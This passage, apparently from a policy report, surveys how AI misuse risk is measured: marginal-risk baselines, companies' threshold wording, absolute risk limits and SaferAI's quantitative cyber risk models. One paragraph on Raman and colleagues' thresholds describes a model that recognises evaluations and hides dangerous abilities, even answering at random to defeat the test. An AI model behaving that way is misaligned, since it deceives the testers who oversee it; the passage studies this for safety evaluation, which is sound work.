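The answer also depends on which alternative the analyst chooses. In a hypothetical case, 10% of attackers would succeed with a search engine, 14% with a closed model and 15% with an open version of that model. Releasing the open version would raise the success rate by five percentage points if attackers otherwise had only search engines, but by just one point if they could already use the closed model. Kapoor and colleagues recommend examining the closed model as critically as the open one, since people also get around the safeguards on closed models.

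### Marginal risk in official guidance

The US government adopted a similar approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second draft of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute at the time. Its announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes from the first version.

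NIST defines marginal risk as the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. Before training a model, a developer writes threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, and the harm that could follow. For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of the harm, and measures how much the model adds to the tools the attacker already has, including existing AI models.

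A model can add risk under this definition without making anything newly possible. NIST asks developers to consider whether the model would make an attack cheaper, more effective or more frequent. A model's marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A professional laboratory that can already synthesise a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot, while a novice might gain a lot.

NIST suggests that developers who cannot afford laboratory trials could instead compare their model with a "proxy model", a similar model already in wide use whose risks are better understood. If researchers have tested model A in a laboratory and model B does much worse than A on written questions about laboratory problems, the developer of B might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

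This reasoning works only if the trial showed that model A was safe. But in NIST's example, the trial found that A gave "sufficient uplift for viral synthesis". B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous, so "sufficient" may be a mistake for "insufficient". Even with that correction, the developer relies on written questions to predict practical help, and benchmark scores poorly predicted what happened in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

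### How companies word the comparison

Several companies include a comparison with existing tools in their safety frameworks, but they word it differently. Suppose a novice can complete a dangerous task in 200 hours with a search engine or in 100 hours with a new model. Has the model crossed the threshold?

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a specific route to a catastrophe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, Meta looked for outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' advanced models. A model would not meet such a threshold by helping a novice with a task they could already finish using a search engine.

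But a small detail in the scenario can change the verdict. A novice who would give up after 150 hours can finish the task with the model but not with the search engine. For anyone with a deadline, a limited budget or limited patience, saving time can make the task possible. An assessor who describes the task without a time limit will therefore miss some people who could complete it only with the model.

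Meta has since revised its wording. In most cases, the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, uses the test of whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. It keeps the old phrase, "uniquely enable", in the most serious category, for models whose release could uniquely enable a scenario when Meta cannot adequately reduce the risk. It also treats an outcome as "net new" if people could not achieve it at the same scale or cost, or with the same level of skill, without general-purpose AI.

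Under these rules, whether the novice's speedup counts depends on the type of threat. Meta's cyber scenarios explicitly cover attacks that take significantly less time or money than they would without advanced AI, so halving the time could well count. For biological and chemical weapons, the closest scenario describes small groups acquiring enough scientific ability to succeed, and a novice who could already succeed has not clearly acquired any. However, Meta does count meaningful acceleration for well-resourced groups developing new biological agents.

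Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), like an earlier edition, asks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking a weapon or planning a highly disruptive cyberattack. The overall assessment in the 2026 edition also considers "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools, including open models. A saving of 100 hours would count as marginal uplift unless an open model already saves the same 100 hours. Even then, the lack of marginal uplift would be only one factor among several.

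Under Amazon's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, the test is "material 'uplift'" beyond public research and existing tools. Halving the time would meet that test if Amazon considers the reduction material.

| Wording | Compared with | Model that halves a novice's time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, first version: "uniquely enable" | Existing tools, including other advanced models | Below the threshold, unless the scenario has a time limit |
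| Meta, second version: "substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Probably above it for cyberattacks, unclear for biological weapons |
| Microsoft: "marginal capability uplift" | Available tools, including open models | Counts towards a higher rating, unless an open model saves as much time |
| Amazon: "material uplift" | Public research and existing tools | Above it if halving the time is "material" |

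"Substantially", "significant" and "material" don't come with numbers, so the company decides how much is too much after seeing the result. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5 times had their own problems, but an outsider could at least check a result against them.

The choice of baseline also affects whether researchers can measure it. Microsoft's baseline consists of tools that testers can download today, although it shifts whenever someone releases a better open model. Meta's new baseline is more stable because it excludes general-purpose AI, but to measure it, researchers would have to find people who are still willing to work without AI.

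### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answers

All these comparisons assume that testers can recognise success, but sometimes they can't. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it would replace when there are no correct answers to check against. It lists four reasons why the answers may be missing. Some are unknowable, such as what a defendant held in jail would have done if a judge had granted bail. Others arrive late, as when a company hires a supplier whose fraud comes to light years later. Experts could work out some answers, but only at great expense. Organisations may refuse to collect others, such as how accurate their own staff are.

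Chen and colleagues propose using the existing process as the baseline and directly measuring how the new system differs from it. They treat risk as several separate quantities, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost, so a new system can be better on some and worse on others. In their example, two people at an organisation score each funding application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third person steps in if the two overall scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two reviewers with a language model, but nobody knows what score any application truly deserved.

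MARIA offers three kinds of comparison for such cases. One is "predictability", or how stable each system's answers are. Testers submit the same application several times, reword it or change the order of its sections, and see how much the scores change. Large swings show that something other than the application's merits is affecting the score. Small swings are less informative, because a reviewer who gives every application a 3 is perfectly predictable but useless.

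"Capability" covers benchmark results, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers. These figures can show that the AI system does the work faster or reaches the same decisions as people, but not whether those decisions are right. A model trained to copy the reviewers would score well by repeating their mistakes. Chen and colleagues also assume that a more capable system could do more harm if left uncontrolled, so a higher score may mean better work, greater danger or both.

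To test "interaction dominance", the two systems compete in games with simple, automatic scoring. In one game, each tries to change the other's mind and loses points for changing its own without good reason. In another, each tries to predict the other's next move. Such games can expose weaknesses that appear only under pressure, such as a model that abandons a sound assessment when someone argues with it. Winning shows that a system is harder to outmanoeuvre, but it doesn't show that the system's assessments are better.

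MARIA ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If the language model gives steadier scores than the human reviewer but is easier to persuade to change them, the two are "incomparable", and the testers must run further tests or add assumptions. This rule prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one on another, but it will often leave systems unranked. The case study covers only the first two of MARIA's four phases, so it does not test the final ranking.

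The method also assumes that the existing process carries an acceptable risk. Chen and colleagues admit that people often accept a process because it has not yet failed badly or because nobody has found a better one. That may be good enough for reviewing funding applications, but it is a much weaker starting point for biological weapons, where nobody ever approved the present level of risk and a long period without a major attack is weak evidence of how likely the next one is. MARIA is more useful to safety testers for directing scarce expertise. They can use it to find where a new model behaves differently from an older one, then ask specialists to examine those cases first.

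### What the comparison still requires

The most practical objection to the second position is that data on existing tools are often missing too. NIST acknowledges that the baseline risk is hard to estimate because there have been few chemical and biological attacks. Finding out what a novice can do with a search engine requires a control group, with all the expense of the first position.

The difference between two measurements can be less certain than either measurement. Suppose a trial finds that 20% of people succeed with existing tools and 35% with the new model, each plus or minus 10 points. The difference is 15 points, but its margin of error is about 14, because the errors in the two measurements combine. Subtraction removes only the errors that both groups share. If a generous grader raises both success rates by five points, for instance, the difference stays the same.

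Testers must also choose the right tools for the control group. NIST points out that attackers may already have something that works better for them than a foundation model. A control group with only a search engine would then make the new model look more dangerous than it is. Testers can also underestimate the danger if they assume that the number of attempts stays fixed. NIST warns that help from a model could make a daunting project seem manageable, or remove the need to find collaborators. If ten people a year attempt an attack and 5% succeed, there is one success every two years on average. If ten more people a year try because of the model, there is one every year, although nobody's chance of success has changed. An uplift trial would miss this increase because the researchers decide who takes part.

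A deeper objection is that nobody can observe whether a harm would have occurred without a particular model. After an attack, investigators might find that the attacker used a chatbot, but they cannot rerun events without it.

Supporters have a good reply when the question is about average effects. Medical researchers never see the same patient both with and without a drug, but they can estimate its average effect by randomly assigning patients to groups, and an uplift trial works the same way. For common harms, such as phishing, researchers can also compare the number of incidents before and after a tool appears, although other things may have changed in the meantime. To check developers' judgement, NIST suggests that they compare their past risk assessments with what happened after similar models came out, to reveal repeated errors.

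These replies do not justify the word "uniquely". A trial can show that a model helps more than a particular set of tools does. To show that a model uniquely enables an attack, an assessor would have to rule out every other route, including different software, a hired specialist and a rival model, and no number of failed attempts can do that. A company that waits for such proof before restricting a model will almost never have to restrict one. "Substantially contribute" is vaguer, but a trial can estimate how much a model contributes.

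Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which better data would not close. Their framework covers known risks, and nobody can compare a model with existing tools for a harm that nobody has thought of. They also say the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh marginal risk against benefits.

When data on existing tools are missing, an assessor can still put an upper limit on a model's contribution, because a model cannot account for more successes than people achieve with it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded, so at most four could owe their success to the models. This would be true even without a control group. The limit is useful while success is rare. If 60% of people succeed with a later model, its contribution could be anything from zero to 60 percentage points, and only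 evidence about the existing tools can narrow the range.

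## The third position: set absolute limits that need no comparison

Supporters of the third position would decide in advance how much harm society is willing to tolerate, then hold every AI system to that limit, whatever other tools exist. A comparison with a search engine can show that a model adds little risk, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable. A biological attack does the same harm to its victims even if the attacker could have used an older model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that the existing dangers in a field do not justify accepting an equally dangerous AI system.

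A limit on harm also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can measure the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each may unintentionally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other.

Setting the limit in advance matters because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. The company can still look for the cheapest safeguards that meet a limit on harm. Such a limit can also cover the whole industry. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, notes that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies, while discussions of risk management often focus on one company at a time.

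### What other industries tolerate

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from industries that have used such limits for decades:

| Setting | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | not stated |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
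| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

Many industries have a middle zone, where operators must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. This is only half of a risk threshold, because it defines how severe such an event is but not what likelihood is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

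Regulators must also decide what a limit covers. For rocket launches, US regulators once set separate limits of 0.00003 for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 0.0001 for all three combined, which left the total about the same. Applying the new limit to each danger separately would have tripled the total. The same mistake is possible with AI if several companies each use the full limit meant for the whole industry.

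Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits covering a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle. But a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so a 12-month limit could miss the harm from a model released today.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Testers can't directly measure whether a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which testers can check. A regulator or company first decides how much risk to tolerate. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. They work backwards through those steps to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

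Suppose that a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty biological attack, and that analysts expect five attempts a year:

highest tolerable success rate per attempt = 0.0001 ÷ 5 = 0.00002

The limit on each attempt's chance of success is therefore 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. If attempts without AI already succeed 0.001% of the time, the model may raise that rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. If they already succeed 0.002% of the time, the model may not raise the rate at all.

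The government can choose its limit without a baseline, but analysts need one to work out the model's share. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that for harms that already exist, such as cyberattacks, someone must estimate the present risk before setting the threshold. For these harms, they would usually limit the increase caused by AI rather than the total risk. The baseline also includes the expected number of attempts. If the model encouraged five more people a year to try, the tolerable success rate would fall to 0.001%, a rate that attempts without AI have already reached.

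To turn this limit into a capability threshold, suppose an attacker needs a workable written protocol and must then obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it. Without AI, 1% of people who try get a workable protocol, and 0.1% of those who have one complete the later steps. Multiplying these gives the 0.001% success rate above. If the model helps only with protocols, the overall rate reaches the 0.002% limit when 2% of people get a workable one. The capability threshold is therefore a 2% success rate at writing protocols among novices who use the model.

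Testers can check a model against this threshold without a control group. If 150 novices use the model and none succeeds, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 2%. An uplift trial would need thousands of people to reliably detect a rise from 1% to 2%. However, if 1% of novices can succeed without help, a test with 150 people would wrongly flag a useless model about 78% of the time, because at least one of them would succeed anyway. Testers need to know the baseline to choose a sample large enough to avoid this.

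The threshold also depends on the chance of completing the later steps, which nobody can safely measure:

| Chance of completing the later steps | Overall success rate without AI | Capability threshold for protocols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2%, which people already exceed without AI |

In the last row, the existing risk is five times the tolerated level. Restricting a new model could stop that risk from growing but could not bring it down to the tolerated level.

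A capability threshold must also be practical. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say it should be convenient to measure, closely connected to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They suggest a cyber threshold based on whether a model can write malicious code that spreads through a network undetected by standard security software. Testers could check this without human participants, but the result would depend on which security software they count as standard.

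### Risk tiers and proposed limits

Caputo and colleagues would sort AI systems into risk tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", according to the harm they are expected to cause. Each tier has required safeguards. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable, while for serious harm a 1% chance might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The memo does not propose these figures as actual limits.

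If a model's risk is too high, the developer must either add safeguards until the model falls into a lower tier or not release it. With a "risk budget", the developer can choose safeguards by comparing each one's cost with how much it reduces the risk. Caputo and colleagues also consider letting regulators require some safeguards regardless of cost, such as protection against theft of a model's weights. Such requirements may work better while nobody knows precisely how much each safeguard helps.

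Because estimates can be wrong, Caputo and colleagues add safety buffers, which are larger when measurements are poor or the possible harm is severe. For instance, if an estimate could be ten times too low, a developer facing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to show an estimated risk below 1 in 100,000. A model can move to a higher tier after release without becoming more capable if someone finds a way around its safeguards or a skilled new group of attackers appears.

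Some harms are hard to express in numbers, such as damage to public information or the loss of human control over an AI system. For these, Caputo and colleagues suggest describing a harmful scenario in detail. The full scenario defines the highest tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. If this is impossible, developers would base the tiers on capabilities.

Raman and colleagues propose specific numbers. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because waiting for reliable estimates could mean acting only after a disaster. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at any relevant stage of an attack:

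- raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 percentage points
- closes at least half the gap between novices and experts, if this is a gain of at least 10 percentage points.

Setting the last threshold halfway to expert level leaves a margin of safety, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Recent models may already have crossed that threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' study, language models raised novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test by 23 percentage points, to above the experts' average, although the test covers only part of what an attacker needs to know.

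All three criteria measure uplift, so they still require a baseline. Raman and colleagues call the 25-point gain an "absolute increase", but they mean a difference in percentage points rather than a limit on total risk. Such a gain could also push risk far above a strict threshold. In the invented example, raising the share of people with a workable protocol from 1% to 26% would increase the yearly chance of an attack to about 1 in 770, which is 13 times the tolerated level.

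A model that recognises when it is being tested could hide its dangerous abilities. Raman and colleagues would therefore also treat a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe. The baseline here is random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, so nobody needs to measure it. But a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random, so they have less confidence in this threshold than in a general rule against models that can substantially and persistently deceive their testers.

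### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their levels

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could create unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

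Anthropic uses the names CB-1 and CB-2 for its thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones. Most of the two companies' levels contain a comparison:

| Level | What the model can do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats | Novices with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention | What experts could do without it, for the first part only |
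| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Attackers' present limits |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None stated, but it depends on current defences |
| OpenAI High, AI research | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer | The same researchers in 2024 |
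| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use potentially catastrophic weapons | What those people could do without it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in developing new weapons from start to finish | World-leading specialists |

The word "help" often implies a comparison. CB-1, as quoted in *CB Threat Models*, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic training but does not specify which tools people with that training would otherwise have. A textbook would help them too, so testers must choose the comparison themselves. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, which makes the comparison clearer but requires testers to recreate the conditions that existed before ChatGPT.

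Small changes in a threshold's wording can change what testers have to compare. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier version as focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version depends on whether a model could replace world-leading specialists. Testers could check the first version with an uplift trial, but the second requires comparing the model with a very small number of people. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team but cannot replace a leading specialist might cross only the earlier threshold.

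A limit that seems absolute can still depend on a baseline. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* notes that one of Anthropic's early, tentative thresholds required the risk of AI misuse to be roughly equal to the risk of misuse without AI. To apply this threshold, an evaluator would first have to estimate the risk without AI.

OpenAI's Critical levels for cyberattacks and for making a biological threat without human intervention come closest to absolute limits. Testers can give the model a safe version of the task and see whether it succeeds. Such levels are no longer remote. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. But a model may be dangerous long before it can carry out an attack alone. At lower levels of ability, testers have to measure how much it helps people, which requires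 a baseline.

### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

The main objection to risk thresholds is that the probabilities are too uncertain, and Koessler and colleagues agree that this is the biggest limitation of such thresholds. The probabilities are uncertain because of the lack of past incidents and because the relevant information is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers.

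Supporters can reply that a rough estimate is sometimes enough, because the decision depends only on which side of the limit the risk falls. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics disputed its assumptions, but nearly all of the range is above a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. The decision would be the same whether the true risk was 5 or 18 times the limit. An estimate is much less useful when its range extends far above and below the limit, as in the invented example, where the capability threshold could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

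For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, rather than automatically stop. A company that releases a model is judging some level of risk acceptable, even if it never estimates that risk.

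Companies may also lower their estimates to stay within a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate the probability of different stages of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but shared optimism would still distort it. If five assessors each gave half the true probability for their stage, the combined probability would be 32 times too low. Regulators would therefore need to check the estimates, and perhaps make their own.

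### Whether the limits are arbitrary

Critics have good reason to call such limits arbitrary. The UK and Swiss limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Other regulators looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities, such as driving.

Few regulators have systematically weighed risks against benefits. Maritime regulators tried to do so by calculating how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks and applying the same ratio to shipping, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

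Supporters of absolute limits also disagree about whether benefits should count. Raman and colleagues say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for a technology with greater benefits. Caputo and colleagues want to include benefits eventually, but would focus on harm until researchers can compare the two properly. Better measurements could help researchers compare them, but people would still have to decide how many deaths a benefit is worth.

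A company that leaves out the number must still decide what counts as "significant" help, so its decision is no less arbitrary. Outsiders can challenge a published number before anyone knows which models it will restrict, and they could also set it themselves. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

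Using two limits, as the UK nuclear industry does, also makes the exact numbers less important. If the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 and the lower one is 1 in a million, a model with a risk of 1 in 100,000 falls between them, and still would if either limit were doubled or halved. The developer could release it, but only after making every reasonably practicable reduction in risk.

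## Estimating the baseline from models and expert judgement

A company can't tell whether a model stays within a limit on harm unless it has some figure for that harm. In the invented example of biological attacks, the figure depended on how often attacks would succeed without AI, which nobody has measured. Supporters of the fourth position would estimate such figures by stating every assumption, giving a range instead of a single number, and carrying the range through to the final result.

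Some baselines can't be measured in a trial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers can't realistically test how much AI helps a state's best hackers spy on their targets. Trials also cover only the models that exist today, while a company planning its safeguards has to consider the next ones. And trials can't show how many more people AI would encourage to attempt an attack. Estimates can cover all of this, but they are less reliable than trials.

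*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) argues that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage hardly changes, analysts have good reason to think that one of their assumptions is wrong, and they can look for it. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be consistent with almost any outcome. Numbers also help locate disagreements. Two specialists who both call a risk "high" may discover that one expects more attackers and the other expects each attack to do more harm.

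### From a scenario to a yearly loss

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published both papers in December 2025. The six-step method draws heavily on nuclear power and other industries that have had to estimate the chance of rare accidents.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. SaferAI's initial lists allowed 560 combinations, far too many to study, so the team kept those that were realistic, historically common and likely to change because of AI. It excluded, for example, attacks by amateur hackers on a well-guarded defence contractor.

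The next step is to break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The chance of success is usually the hardest of these to estimate, so analysts divide it into the stages of an attack. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into a company's network, run its own code there, gain wider access, spread to other machines, lock the files and persuade the company to pay. If every stage is necessary, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Questions about a single stage are easier to answer and to match with a test of AI ability. But any division into stages can leave out a route that nobody thought of, and experts who have different routes in mind may give estimates that can't be combined.

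Analysts then estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers make little or no use of AI. They rely on past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which shows that he was reading carefully and could spot figures that conflicted with his own knowledge, but not that the other nine were correct.

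In the fourth step, analysts link each factor to a test result. They look for a benchmark whose tasks resemble the relevant part of the attack and on which the best models still score well below the maximum, then rank the tasks by difficulty.

Analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists, to turn test results into estimates of risk. They typically ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then to estimate the chance that a crime group with that model could write a particular kind of malware. The experts answer the same question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve from test scores to risk, which analysts can use to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

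The procedure is a version of the Delphi method, in which specialists estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. For each question, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It draws a value for each factor from the ranges one expert gave, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this many times. Because the values in each draw come from the same expert, they reflect a view that one person actually holds. The results form a spread of possible losses, which analysts can use to estimate the chance that the loss will exceed a given amount.

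### What an uncertain baseline does to the answer

An invented example shows how the parts fit together:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $28.8 million | 2.88 |

AI adds $18.8 million a year. No single change looks dramatic, but together they nearly triple the loss.

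Suppose nobody has measured the 5%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. If the multipliers stay the same, the yearly loss without AI is between $4 million and $20 million, and AI increases it by between about $7.5 million and $37.6 million. The loss with AI is 2.88 times the loss without it throughout the range. A company that tolerates an increase of at most $5 million would not need a better baseline, because the increase exceeds that limit throughout the range. A company with a limit of $20 million would need one, because the increase could fall on either side of that limit.

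The result also depends on the assumption that the multipliers stay the same. If AI instead adds three percentage points to the chance of success, whatever the starting point, the increase runs from $14 million to $26.8 million, a much narrower range. Anyone running a panel therefore needs to find out whether the experts have a proportional or a fixed gain in mind.

The factors can also affect each other, since a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. If a success rate of 8% attracted 150 attackers instead of 120, the increase would be $26 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not include this link.

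### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from an amateur sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or passwords, to a leading state's best hackers stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer. The others are data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen login details, floods of traffic that knock a bank's services offline, ransomware attacks on smaller and larger companies, and sabotage of smaller and larger electricity networks. The team measured all the harm in US dollars.

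The baseline figures came from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press. Most of the data covered the previous two or three years, when attackers already had chatbots but probably got little help from them. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions.

Data on cyberattacks are poor. Attackers rarely describe their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give very different values for what is supposedly the same statistic. Newer data would not necessarily help, because they include more attacks that used AI. The best evidence for a baseline without AI is therefore getting older while cybercrime keeps changing.

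The baseline in the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, for example, gave attackers a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running their code, 70% of gaining wider access, 65% of spreading, 80% of deploying the ransomware and about 30% of being paid. Multiplied together, these come to about 3.3%, before allowing for any other stages that attackers nearly always complete. If AI raised each of the six figures by a tenth of its value, the overall chance of success would rise by 77%, but a test of any one stage would show only a 10% increase.

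To find out what AI adds, the team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on this one scenario. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates in the first round, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI ability, and then reconsider them in a second. The process took weeks or months, even though the team left out stages at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time.

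For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of people. They told it to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

According to these estimates, the AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. A model able to solve every task in the two benchmarks the team used would increase the losses further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

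In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found another cause in how the simulated experts described their uncertainty. For quantities such as the loss per attack, the team used a distribution with this average:

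average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $10 million. The average is about $2.4 million because the high values pull it up. An expert then estimates that with AI the loss is most likely $1.1 million, with a range from $0.9 million to $1.3 million, so the average is now $1.1 million. The most likely loss has risen, but the estimated risk has fallen by more than half because the expert gave a narrower range. Several of the simulated experts' answers had this problem, so the two reductions are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

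The link from test scores to ability is another weak point. The best result the team had for BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, came from an OpenAI system that found five. On SaferAI's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those and three much harder ones. The expert estimates therefore describe a model with quite different strengths from the one tested.

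Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and these problems show why. Their models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. For instance, the human experts disagreed about whether a lack of technical skill keeps people out of ransomware. Some pointed out that a leading gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a better AI model would not help them pay. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. An investigator could look for evidence on this question, and the answer would improve the estimate more than another benchmark score would.

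### Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

A baseline estimate soon goes out of date, so analysts need a way to revise it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of AI-written scam messages or the number of attacks. Arrows show which nodes influence which others, and probabilities measure how strong each influence is. When analysts learn the value of one node, they can recalculate the probabilities of all the others. SaferAI's nine models are also Bayesian networks, but Jackson and colleagues mainly want to track how close AI is to a risk threshold over time.

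Here is an invented network with only two nodes. Analysts think there is a 30% chance that criminals are using AI to write most of their phishing messages. If so, there is a 60% chance that successful scams will rise sharply this year. If not, the chance is 20%. Successful scams then do rise sharply. The revised probability that criminals are mostly using AI is

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 56%

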